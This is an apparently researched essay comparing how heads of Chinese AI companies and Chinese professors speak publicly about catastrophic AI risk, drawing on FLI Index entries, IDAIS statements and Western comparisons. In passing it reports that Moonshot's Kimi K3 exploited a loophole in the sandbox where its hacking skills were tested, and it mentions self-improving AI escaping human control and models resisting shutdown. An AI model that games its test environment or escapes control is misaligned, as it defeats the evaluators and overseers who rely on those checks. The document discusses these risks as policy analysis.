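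DeepSeek's employees have been more outspoken. In November 2025 the researcher Chen Deli told a large state-backed technology conference that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI would eventually free people from work altogether, which would "shake society to its core". The Future of Life Institute recorded the speech the following month. Chen described society-wide harm, which counts as catastrophic risk, but he did not mention loss of control or extinction. The scale has no level for this kind of warning, so it is rated level 1, which makes it look milder than it was.

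A DeepSeek developer was blunter in a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat on 14 September 2026. He wrote that humanity has never hesitated to destroy itself. Even if he resigned or sabotaged the training of a model, he wrote, other companies' models would keep advancing, so he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race. He thought AI could lead to abundance for everyone or to a ruined world in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He was especially hostile to Anthropic, writing that its control of the most advanced AI would be, with some exaggeration, like Hitler getting the atom bomb first. More than 100,000 people viewed the post within two days, and on the second day he wrote that it was only his personal opinion, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (*中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, 2026).

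His remark about self-destruction comes close to level 3, although the danger he described came more from people competing for power than from machines escaping control. He also made the same argument about rivals that Zhang Ya-Qin gave for refusing to sign the pause letter.

### Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Huawei

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech about a road to superintelligence. A month later Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao signed a call to prohibit it. In both editions of its *AI Safety Index* published since then, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Alibaba's leaders rarely engage with extreme risk in public. Each edition gives this judgment in one sentence, without citing a source or mentioning the speech, so it is weak evidence about Wu and doesn't show what he believes.

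Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has rejected fear as a reason to stop developing AI. In a talk in Beijing in January 2026, he quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, about why people should go on developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of what civilisation can achieve, and that people can't let fear stop progress. Yang's remarks fall below level 1 because he offered no view on how to make AI safe, and they argue directly against a halt. Moonshot has since had a minor safety incident. According to the American company Frontier Security, cited by Thorbecke, its Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were checking its hacking skills.

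Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, isn't quite a sitting head as defined here, but he speaks for a company that builds models. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Xu treated the risks as real but drew the opposite conclusion to Zeng Yi's.

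MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, should count as unknown, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't assess his company and nothing else in this comparison shows him raising or avoiding the subject of AI catastrophe.

### A professor and company staff on the same stage

Yang gave the talk at AGI-Next, a meeting that Tsinghua and Zhipu held on 10 January 2026. The meeting allows an unusually fair comparison because company leaders and a senior professor spoke to the same audience on the same day. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an English translation of about half the transcript.

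The panel consisted of Tang Jie of Zhipu, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong. The moderator gave them four topics, none of them safety: how AI companies will specialise, what the next technical breakthrough will be, what to do about agents, and whether a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. The moderator expected agents to do one or two weeks of human work without supervision before the end of the year, and the panellists discussed who would make money from this. Lin called the question about whether a Chinese company could lead a dangerous one, and put the chance at 20 percent.

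In the closing speech, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said people want AI to take on harder and harder tasks but fear that it may surpass them and become a new kind of "subject", a being with demands of its own. He said they most fear a machine with consciousness. But people who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead", he said, as long as they deal with governance and with alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want.

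The comparison supports the idea of a gap. Company staff spent the day on what AI could do, and only Zhang, a professor, asked what happens if it surpasses people. But the organisers had asked Zhang for a broad view of the future, and they had asked the panel about business and engineering. Yang Qiang, the other academic, talked about privacy and company strategy and didn't raise the danger either. ChinaTalk also left out half the discussion, so it may have cut a remark about risk.

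### AI that improves itself

During 2026, Chinese developers talked more and more openly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and then uses them to make further improvements. One would expect company heads to mention danger on this topic more than on any other. Some companies are now working towards something the IDAIS red lines would forbid.

In March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that developers could already see a practical way to achieve it. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, set her remarks beside a statement from Anthropic, which had just called for the option of a temporary worldwide pause because self-improving AI could escape human control. In September, researchers from Chinese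 universities and technology companies set out five stages towards AI that improves without human help, in a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, and neither contains a warning. Tang Jie did warn that self-improvement, which he called a critical path to AGI, would create new risks for human oversight, according to Levi Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. This is level 2, and again it came from Zhipu.

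Officials were more direct than most of the companies. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raised the question of whether it could exceed human control. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Company heads who mentioned this danger afterwards would only have been repeating what the Party's journal had already published.

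jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, their leaders expect machines that can do people's jobs but not machines that people can't control. That fits Robin Li, who worries about employment and doubts that one model could outdo everyone at everything. It also fits Chen Deli's speech. It doesn't fit Eddie Wu, who has spoken publicly about a road to superintelligence.

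### What the FLI Index counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, is the best systematic record of what company leaders say. The July 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement", assesses whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves and back it with evidence. It also considers how often they do so, how specific they are and how prominent the occasion is. Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements all count. Technical papers, safety frameworks and the documents that accompany new models don't, because other indicators cover them.

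The institute writes a short entry on each company for this indicator, but outside reviewers give each company a single grade for a group of ten indicators on information sharing, weighing them as they see fit. The entries are therefore more useful than the grades. The table summarises the entries and shows who signed the Statement on Superintelligence and who answered the institute's survey.

| Company | What its leaders say about extreme risk | Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence | Answered the survey |
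|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive warns often | 6 staff, no leaders | Yes |
| OpenAI | Chief executive warns sometimes, with growing optimism | 4 staff, no leaders | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders warn regularly, Google's do not | 5 staff, no leaders | Yes |
| Meta | Said little in the past, more since 2025 | Nobody | Yes |
| Zhipu | Chief executive and chief scientist accept the need to prepare | Chief executive | Yes |
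| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely engage with it | Nobody | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk warns, the company does not | Nobody | No |
| DeepSeek | Founder does not discuss it, staff do a little | Nobody | No |
| Mistral | Chief executive dismisses it | Nobody | No |

The DeepSeek entry rests on Chen Deli's speech, Liang's low profile, a reported official instruction on dealing with the media, and a September 2025 talk about ethical guardrails by the company's head of AI governance. In December 2025 the institute had written that DeepSeek's staff were "increasingly engaging" with existential risk. By July it had softened this to "a little more" and had added no new examples from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. Over the same period it added an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent, and courtroom testimony in which Musk said AI "could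 kill us all".

The most dismissive entry is from a European, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, who has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics". None of the Chinese heads has gone that far in public. Li doubts that AGI makes sense as an idea, and Yang doesn't want fear to stop progress, but neither has accused the people giving these warnings of bad faith.

Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D− overall and DeepSeek an F. Anthropic came first with a C+. These grades cover topics from privacy to whistleblowing, so they are weak evidence of whether a chief executive speaks frankly. Frank talk also doesn't guarantee cautious behaviour. The institute noted that Anthropic had weakened its commitments to act alone even as its warnings became sharper.

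### What the Index could be missing

The institute relies heavily on English sources for Chinese companies. Its DeepSeek entry links to the *South China Morning Post* and Reuters, and its Alibaba entry has no links. Chinese speakers may also use different terms. Thorbecke reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that people in the West underestimate Chinese work on self-improvement partly because Chinese researchers have other names for it. Anyone searching for "recursive self-improvement" would miss Luo's "self-evolution" and the "autonomous learning" that the AGI-Next panel discussed. Searches for talk of danger could miss statements for the same reason.

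The Chinese-language material above mainly changes the picture of company staff. It includes the WeChat post about humanity destroying itself, which readers of English newspapers would not easily have found. On company heads, it adds only Yang's line about fear, which makes the gap look wider. The sample is small, and a thorough search of Chinese interviews could still turn up a warning from Wu or Yan. Much of what the professors say is also in Chinese, so the language barrier can create a false gap only if it hides more of what executives say than of what professors say. That is possible, since professors speak at foreign conferences more often.

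Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, but that matters little for this indicator. The survey asks about whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams, and its headings don't cover what leaders say in public. xAI didn't answer either, yet its entry includes many warnings from Musk, because he gives them in public.

The institute's views are a more serious concern. It campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether companies have endorsed its own statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers share its worries. One of them is Zeng Yi, who is among the most outspoken professors in this comparison. This could lower the grades of companies whose leaders disagree with him. It is less likely to make the institute overlook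 a warning from a Chinese chief executive, since the institute would have good reason to publicise it.

The institute's deliberate exclusions probably matter more. Liang's paper on untrustworthy agents doesn't count towards this indicator, and DeepSeek's new risk policy won't either. The reviewers found that Alibaba had been more open than its peers about how its models misbehave, while its leaders said almost nothing in public. If Chinese companies prefer to deal with danger in technical documents, an indicator of public speech will make them look less concerned than they are. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the leak about Liang, the WeChat post and most of the talk about self-improvement.

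### Who was asked

Invitations limit what can be inferred from the IDAIS lists, and also from the published lists for the CAIS statement and the Statement on Superintelligence, which name the people who signed but not those who were invited and declined. The lists don't show, for example, whether the Center for AI Safety invited Robin Li to sign in 2023. American organisers would have found it easier to reach the heads of American laboratories, whom they often knew already.

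This excuse is weaker for the Statement on Superintelligence. More than 65,000 people had signed it when the institute reported the count in its newsletter, so nobody needed a personal invitation. Zhang Peng's signature shows that the head of a Chinese AI company could sign. Fifteen current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, while the institute found nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba. But an engineer in San Francisco is more likely than one in Hangzhou to come across a letter in English from an American campaign group.

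Invitations can't explain what company heads say when they choose their own subject. Yang brought up fear of AI himself in a Chinese-language keynote at a Chinese event, and Li raised the pause letter unprompted. Both had thought about the warnings at least enough to argue against them.

### How large the gap is

Except at Zhipu, none of the sitting heads covered here has named loss of control as a danger in his own words. Most of the prominent professors and former executives have, and several have reached level 3 or 4. The gap therefore starts between level 1 and level 2, which is lower on the scale than one might expect, since a company head could name loss of control without mentioning extinction or asking anyone to stop.

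The evidence for this is uneven. Liang rarely speaks, the record on Wu is one sentence from an American institute, and Yan's views are unknown. Only Li, Yang and Xu have said enough for their silence on loss of control to mean much, and all three have commented on the wider debate. Li argued that regulation should follow the technology, Yang said fear shouldn't stop progress, and Xu said China may not be advanced enough to feel the risks. Some of their apparent reticence is disagreement, or at least a public position that sounds like it.

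The comparison also makes professors seem more outspoken than most of them are. Zeng, Yao and the others are well known in this debate because they speak about catastrophe. China has thousands of other academics working on AI, and most of them have signed nothing. Only a handful of people run Chinese companies that build leading models, and one of them has called for a prohibition. Company heads may therefore be no less likely to sign than professors. The best-known professors do speak more freely than the best-known company heads, but that doesn't show that Chinese academics in general are frank about catastrophe.

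Heads of Chinese AI companies are much quieter than their American counterparts at level 3, as the signatures on the CAIS statement show. At level 4 the comparison is mixed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause, but all three made their support conditional on others stopping too. Of the heads of the nine companies in the FLI Index, only Zhang Peng signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

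## Role: whether holding the top job keeps people quiet

The role explanation starts from the idea that a chief executive can't warn of catastrophe as a private person. It rests on three claims:

1. Listeners take a chief executive's words as the company's position.
2. A warning from a chief executive therefore has consequences that a professor's warning does not.
3. Chief executives who worry about catastrophe keep quiet to avoid those consequences.

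If all three are true, the same person should speak more freely after leaving the job.

### Whether listeners separate the person from the company

Elon Musk warns about extreme risk while his company xAI does not, which seems to show that listeners can distinguish a chief executive from a company. A chief executive could also say that an opinion is only personal, as the DeepSeek developer did after his WeChat post.

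But the Future of Life Institute still counts Musk's warnings in its entry on xAI, and it treats a leader's signature differently from an employee's. When it tallies a laboratory's signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, it notes separately that nobody from the corporate leadership signed. It says a signature "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint", especially when a leader signs. A chief executive who signs as a private citizen can therefore expect others to hold the company to the statement. Musk can ignore this more easily than most, because he controls his company and no board is likely to dismiss him for talking about extinction.

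### What a warning costs

As early as 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in the hope of getting him to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 newsletter article that draws on a book by the journalist Cade Metz. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. If Musk's warnings bothered him that much, he would have seen giving such a warning himself as far more damaging.

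Talking about danger can also give away secrets. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that people in the industry may worry about revealing what their own systems can do when they discuss safety. A company head who warned that models might soon resist shutdown would be telling competitors something about the company's latest model, while most professors have no such model to protect.

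Academics face career pressures too, which weakens the contrast. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. He said people need to know that such work won't hold their careers back. But Fu was talking about his own career, whereas a chief executive's warning can hurt employees and shareholders who had no say in it. Fu's difficulty was also with funding research, and a senior professor doesn't need a grant to talk about extinction. Andrew Yao, for example, has a Turing Award and little need to build his reputation. Professors like him may speak freely partly because they are near the top of their profession, and not only because they are academics.

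### Whether leaving the job frees people

Former executives often keep ties to industry, as Zhang Ya-Qin does with Baidu and Zhang Hongjiang with ByteDance, so they could still lose money or friends by speaking. But nobody reads Zhang Hongjiang's remarks on extinction as ByteDance's official view, so former executives no longer face the specific constraint in the role explanation.

Two American cases seem to fit. Bill Gates signed the CAIS statement in 2023, three years after giving up his last formal role at Microsoft. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May of that year that AI poses an "existential risk", by which he meant it could harm or kill very many people. But Gates had discussed the need for safety research on smarter-than-human AI back in 2015, when he still had a role at Microsoft, though not the top one. And Schmidt wants the United States to race China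 to AGI, as Obsolete noted, so his frankness about the danger hasn't made him more cautious about building it.

Jeff Bezos doesn't fit this pattern. In 2018, as Amazon's chief executive, he said the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was nothing to worry about. In December 2023, more than two years after handing the job to Andy Jassy, he said powerful AI tools were much more likely to save people than destroy them. He remained chairman, so he hadn't left completely. Still, leaving office can only free people to voice worries they already have, and the simplest reading is that Bezos had never been hiding any.

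### Zhang Ya-Qin at Baidu and afterwards

Zhang Ya-Qin was Baidu's president from 2014 to 2019, second to Robin Li, so he never held the top job. People around him were discussing the dangers of AI throughout those years. In 2015 Li interviewed Musk and Gates, and Musk told him that people should put vastly more effort into making AI safe than into advancing it, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). That September, Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, explained in Fortune (2015) why computers wouldn't take over the world. In April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a technology conference in Beijing by video that AI could "conceivably destroy" humankind, according to CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017).

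A month before Hawking's speech, Zhang had joined a panel on AI at the Boao Forum, an annual gathering of politicians and executives. Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the organiser's summary, lists among the key points that AI replacing people happens only in science fiction films and is impossible in today's world. In the Chinese version, the point is only that it can't happen yet. Neither this point nor its milder version is attributed to Zhang in the summary. According to the summary, he said that breakthroughs would come from combining digital and biological intelligence, and that some machine learning was becoming simpler and needed less data.

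Asked on the same 2017 panel whether AI was likely to replace people, Lu Bai, a professor at Tsinghua, answered "absolutely not". Wang Xiaochuan, chief executive of the search company Sogou, called it absolutely impossible in today's society and said that people are stupid but machines are more so. The professor and the chief executive dismissed the idea with equal confidence, so their jobs made no visible difference.

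Zhang was already talking about safety at Baidu, before he moved to Tsinghua. In October 2018 the company became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a US-based body in which companies and civil society groups discuss how to develop the technology responsibly. In the Partnership's announcement, Zhang said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". This is level 1 on the scale of directness, and he was speaking on behalf of the company, so making the statement was part of his job. Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018) described him as a key figure in bringing Chinese and American experts together on AI ethics.

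The most useful evidence comes from the period after Zhang left Baidu and before ChatGPT. In January 2021, 15 months after leaving, he spoke on a World Economic Forum panel about responsible technology. He was already running his institute at Tsinghua. In the transcript the institute published, he said he wanted AI to be responsive to society's needs, resilient and responsible. He recalled chairing Baidu's committee on data privacy and security, and he compared an algorithm to a baby or a dog that needs the right training and surroundings.

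The moderator then asked Zhang what would do most in the near term to ensure responsible use of AI, and offered international red lines as one possibility. He didn't take up that suggestion, and called instead for open dialogue between governments, universities and companies, and for tools to reduce bias and protect data. One such tool was federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their original data. Less than three years later, he helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, which called for red lines.

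The timing of Zhang's statements suggests that events in AI moved him more than his change of job did. By January 2021 he had left Baidu and had a university post, yet he was still at level 1. He signed the CAIS statement in May 2023, more than three and a half years after leaving the company but only six months after ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 evidence comes from a single panel on ethics in general, which can't establish everything he believed then. But if he had been eager to talk about extinction and had just become free to do so, he would probably have used a question about red lines to raise it.

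This is still compatible with a weaker form of the role explanation. ChatGPT may have made Zhang worry, and his post at Tsinghua may have let him say so. If so, leaving Baidu was necessary for him to speak out but not sufficient. Testing this would require knowing what he would have said in 2023 if he had still been Baidu's president.

### Zhang Hongjiang and Zhou Bowen

Zhang Hongjiang stepped down from Kingsoft in 2016 and founded the Beijing Academy of AI two years later, according to Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang*. At a public panel in Beijing in March 2024, he was already comparing AI with nuclear power, where he had heard that 95 percent of research and development spending on equipment goes into safety. Bit Wise recorded him asking whether AI should spend 10 or 15 percent, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction", which is a level 3 statement. In June 2024, the Financial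 Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* introduced him as one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards.

These warnings came almost eight years after he left Kingsoft, and his views on AI while he was there are unknown, so they don't show whether leaving made him speak. He doesn't always raise extinction. In *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang*, zhangxinyue (2025) reported him saying that superintelligence could make this the first major technological revolution to reduce the number of human jobs. He was speaking as a partner in a venture capital firm, to the founder of a business news site.

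Zhou Bowen worked at IBM for more than a decade and then led AI at JD.com as a senior executive, not as chief executive. He has said that he began thinking about AGI in 2016, but Logogram noted that his public engagement with AI safety is more recent. It began when he was running a state-backed laboratory, which fits the role explanation. However, thinking about AGI in 2016 doesn't mean he feared it then, and ChatGPT could again account for the timing.

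Zhou's present job tests the role explanation, which predicts that the head of a laboratory will be about as careful as the head of a company. Zhou does stay mostly at level 1, but Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 pause letter, doesn't. Huang has been both president and chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Running an organisation that builds models evidently doesn't rule out level 4. The academy is a non-profit, though, so Huang had less to fear from customers and investors than a company head does.

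### What ChatGPT changed for everyone

Warnings about AI became much more common in China after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following year, the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference devoted a full day to the risks of AGI for the first time, Sixth Tone reported. If an executive left a company before ChatGPT appeared and warned about AI afterwards, comparing the person's earlier and later remarks can't show whether the warnings came from leaving the job or from this wider change.

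One way around the problem is to compare people who changed jobs with people who didn't. ChatGPT affected both groups, so a difference between them needs another explanation. The table covers four people for whom there is some evidence from before and after November 2022.

| Person | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Change of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Level 1 in 2018 and 2021 | Levels 3 and 4 | Left Baidu for Tsinghua |
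| Robin Li | Interviewed Musk and Gates about AI in 2015 | Level 1 | None |
| Huang Tiejun | Level 2 in 2021 | Level 4 | Stayed in research |
| Lee Kai-Fu | Worried about jobs and global power in 2017 | Level 1, with a target for safety staff | Started an AI company |

The comparison between Zhang and Li favours the role explanation. They ran the same company, and Li heard Musk's case for worry in person. After ChatGPT, Zhang, who had left the company, began to warn of extinction, while Li, who had stayed, did not. But they may have differed all along. Zhang was already working on AI ethics in 2018, and Li has voiced doubts about AGI. Zhang's move to Tsinghua also changed more than his role, so even if leaving made him more outspoken, the change of role might not be the reason.

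In 2021 Huang and six other researchers published a paper on the security risks of AGI, including models that nobody can interpret and a machine "consciousness" that people can't control. By 2023 he was asking for a pause. He stayed in research throughout, so leaving a company can't explain the change.

Lee Kai-Fu spoke up more about AI safety after he took charge of an AI company, which is the opposite of what the role explanation predicts. Lee, a former president of Google China, was running an investment firm in June 2017 when he wrote a *New York Times* column about the real threats of AI. 科技导报 (2017), a Chinese science magazine, summarised the threats as economic imbalance and a shift in global power. In July 2023 Lee launched an AI start-up, 01.AI. That November, when he had his own model-building company to protect, he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on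 safety. Zhang Ya-Qin made his proposal for 10 percent of funds at the same time, four months before he repeated it at the China Development Forum. Lee's proposal is still level 1, because he asked for more safety work without naming loss of control or extinction.

### Company heads in the West

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in the spring of 2023, gives the clearest testimony that a job can keep people quiet. He said he had resigned so that he could speak with complete freedom about the risks of AI, according to Wen Hui Bao (2023), a Shanghai newspaper. He felt constrained even though he was a vice-president and eminent scientist, far from the top of the company.

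Hinton's case has the same confounder as Zhang's. He told an audience that May that he used to think the danger was remote but now thought it was serious and fairly close. His opinion changed as well as his job, and the new opinion was part of the reason he left. A person who resigns in order to warn people will naturally warn them more afterwards. His resignation shows what he thought he could say at Google, but not that executives who leave for other reasons will also speak up.

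The CAIS statement is harder to reconcile with the role explanation, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it while running their companies. Like Chinese company heads, they had employees and investors to think about, and they were seen as speaking for their companies. Holding the top job is therefore not enough on its own to keep people from talking about extinction.

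Most heads of large American technology companies behave much more like Li. Obsolete reviewed their statements in late 2024 and found that Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI threatens humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Tim Cook of Apple, asked on television about extinction, called for regulation and didn't answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google went further in April 2023, telling an interviewer that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it, which is level 2. But by 2025 he was saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. Company heads in both countries are therefore usually reticent, and the exceptions are the founders of a few laboratories.

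Two pairs of colleagues offer some support for the role explanation. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the CAIS statement, but Nadella didn't. Hassabis signed it, but Pichai, who runs Google DeepMind's parent company, didn't. The two men in each pair worked for the same shareholders, and the more senior one said less. Altman and Amodei don't fit the pattern, since they signed while holding the top job.

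Altman's case also shows that a person's tone can change while their job stays the same. In February 2015, before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was OpenAI's chief executive when he signed the CAIS statement in May 2023, and also that November when he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His title can't explain that change, because he held it both times. Obsolete attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew, but allowed that he might have changed his mind. Amodei's tone has moved in both directions. In October 2024 he published a long, hopeful essay, partly to shed his reputation as a pessimist, and in 2026 he gave what the Future of Life Institute called his company's sharpest public warning so far.

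Some of these men's staff had signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute counted in late 2025, but no one from the leadership had, and that was still true in June 2026. The heads of these companies can say that AI might kill everyone and that careful people should therefore build it, but they can't easily ask governments to prohibit what their companies are trying to make. The duties of the job may therefore restrain them most at level 4, where a warning contradicts the company's own plans.

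That would explain why American company heads stop short of calling for a prohibition, but not why Chinese ones say so little at levels 2 and 3. Chief executives in both countries have broadly similar duties. Altman signed a statement about extinction while in office, so something besides the office must help explain why the heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot have not. Zhang Peng is an exception even at level 4, because he signed the call for a prohibition while running Zhipu.

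### Who gets the job in the first place

Company heads may sound less worried than professors because less worried people become company heads, not because they are hiding their worry. A computer scientist who thinks AI could end in catastrophe has a reason to stay at a university and study the problem, while one who expects enormous benefits has a reason to start a company. Investors will then tend to back founders who believe in the product.

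Holding the top job explains silence better than it explains open disagreement, and some company heads openly disagree with the warnings. Arthur Mensch of Mistral has said that the talk about AGI is "about creating God" and that he, as an atheist, doesn't believe in it. Li and Yang Zhilin have also volunteered arguments against the warnings. An executive who was merely being discreet would have no need to say such things.

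American laboratories show that selection can also work the other way. Altman wrote about the end of humanity before he ran an AI company. Obsolete described the leaders of the main laboratories as people who had long cared about the technology and expected its benefits and dangers to be nearly boundless. Some people who worry about AI evidently decide that they should build it themselves. This may account for much of the difference between the two countries at level 3. The American laboratories formed around people already debating extinction. Li built a search engine and Liang Wenfeng ran a hedge fund, and neither career required them to think about extinction.

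If holding the top job silences people who are worried, a joint statement that many company heads sign at once could bring the worry into the open, because no single company would stand out. But if the worried people never became company heads, few company heads would sign such a statement, however safe it was to do so.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would be to survey Chinese professors and senior executives anonymously, using the same questions about extinction and loss of control. If executives were as worried in private as professors are in public, the job would be the likelier reason for their silence, whereas selection into the job would be likelier if they were much less worried.

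Executives might not trust a promise of anonymity, but researchers can use a list experiment, which doesn't ask anyone for their view on a sensitive statement directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction." If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed an answer. The method needs hundreds of respondents, but only a handful of people run leading AI companies in China, so a survey would also have to include their deputies and research team heads.

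Existing surveys don't cover these academics and executives. In an April 2024 survey of about a thousand students at Tsinghua and Peking University, most rejected the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence. This suggests that studying at a leading Chinese university doesn't by itself make people fear extinction. It also suggests that the outspoken professors are unusual at their own institutions, but it isn't evidence of what executives think.

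Founders' statements from before they had companies would also help. Altman's post of February 2015 is valuable because he had no laboratory to protect at the time. If Yang or Liang expressed similar fears as a young man and later stopped, the job would be a likely cause of his silence. If neither ever showed interest in the subject, selection would be a better explanation. Executives who lose their jobs through a merger or a boardroom dispute would be more informative than Hinton, because they didn't leave in order to speak.

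Private remarks are the closest substitute for a survey, but they are scarce. An employee at one of the leading Western AI companies, who had discussed the founders' concern with them in private, told Obsolete that it was usually genuine. The Chinese example is Liang's remarks, which leaked in July 2026. The parts that spread online revealed no hidden fear of extinction, though people may have shared only the lines that interested them most.

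## Institutional cover: what universities and state bodies make it safe to say

Chinese officials mostly don't treat professors who warn of human extinction as critics, even though the government wants companies to build AI quickly. Institutional cover is one possible explanation. China's leaders haven't decided how dangerous they think advanced AI is, so they have reason to listen to experts. They also want China to have a voice in international talks on the subject. Some scholars hold posts that involve advising officials and meeting foreigners. When these scholars warn of catastrophe, they are doing work their institutions expect of them, and officials can see the warning as a service.

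### Unsettled policy and well-placed scholars

Logogram argues that shrewd people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines, but that experts have considerable leeway on their own subjects while top-level policy is still unclear. Policy on AI safety has often been unclear. In July 2024 the Party's leaders set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks they meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a provincial official writing in *People's Daily* took the goal to include research on keeping general-purpose models under control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs this history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

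Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance, and Zeng Yi is also a member. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the committee published ethical norms that asked people to ensure AI is always under human control. When Xue told *People's Daily* in 2026 that loss of control worried him most, he was developing a point his own committee had already made, so it would be hard for an official to call the remark disloyal.

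Andrew Yao's standing is more personal. In 2024, Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. That summer, at a state-backed AI conference in Shanghai, Yao said people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Few officials would want to rebuke a man Xi had just honoured, even though Xi hadn't praised him for such warnings.

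Universities also publicise this work. In June 2026 Tsinghua University published a news article about the London meeting of IDAIS, with a photograph of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin beside their foreign co-founders. The article included the signatories' warning about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems. It also mentioned that the head of the Safe AI Forum had brought a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March for a joint seminar on safety. The page lists a correspondent, an editor and a reviewer, so at least one person checked the text before it was published. Universities like to advertise their famous professors, and the London declaration was the mildest of the five, but Tsinghua could have published nothing if it thought the subject was dangerous.

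University presidents in China are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities tend to follow national goals. If those goals change, the same officials can withdraw their backing from academics who speak about AI catastrophe.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 a group of these scholars launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The association, which closely fits the cover explanation, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the event.

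The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute had been circulating for months. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly to it. Rival groups then put themselves forward, and websites appeared for purported institutes. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a national research network. The association that emerged brought together existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups. These bodies included Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry.

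The association's main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, they found no separate staff or budget and no sign that it would test Chinese models itself. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

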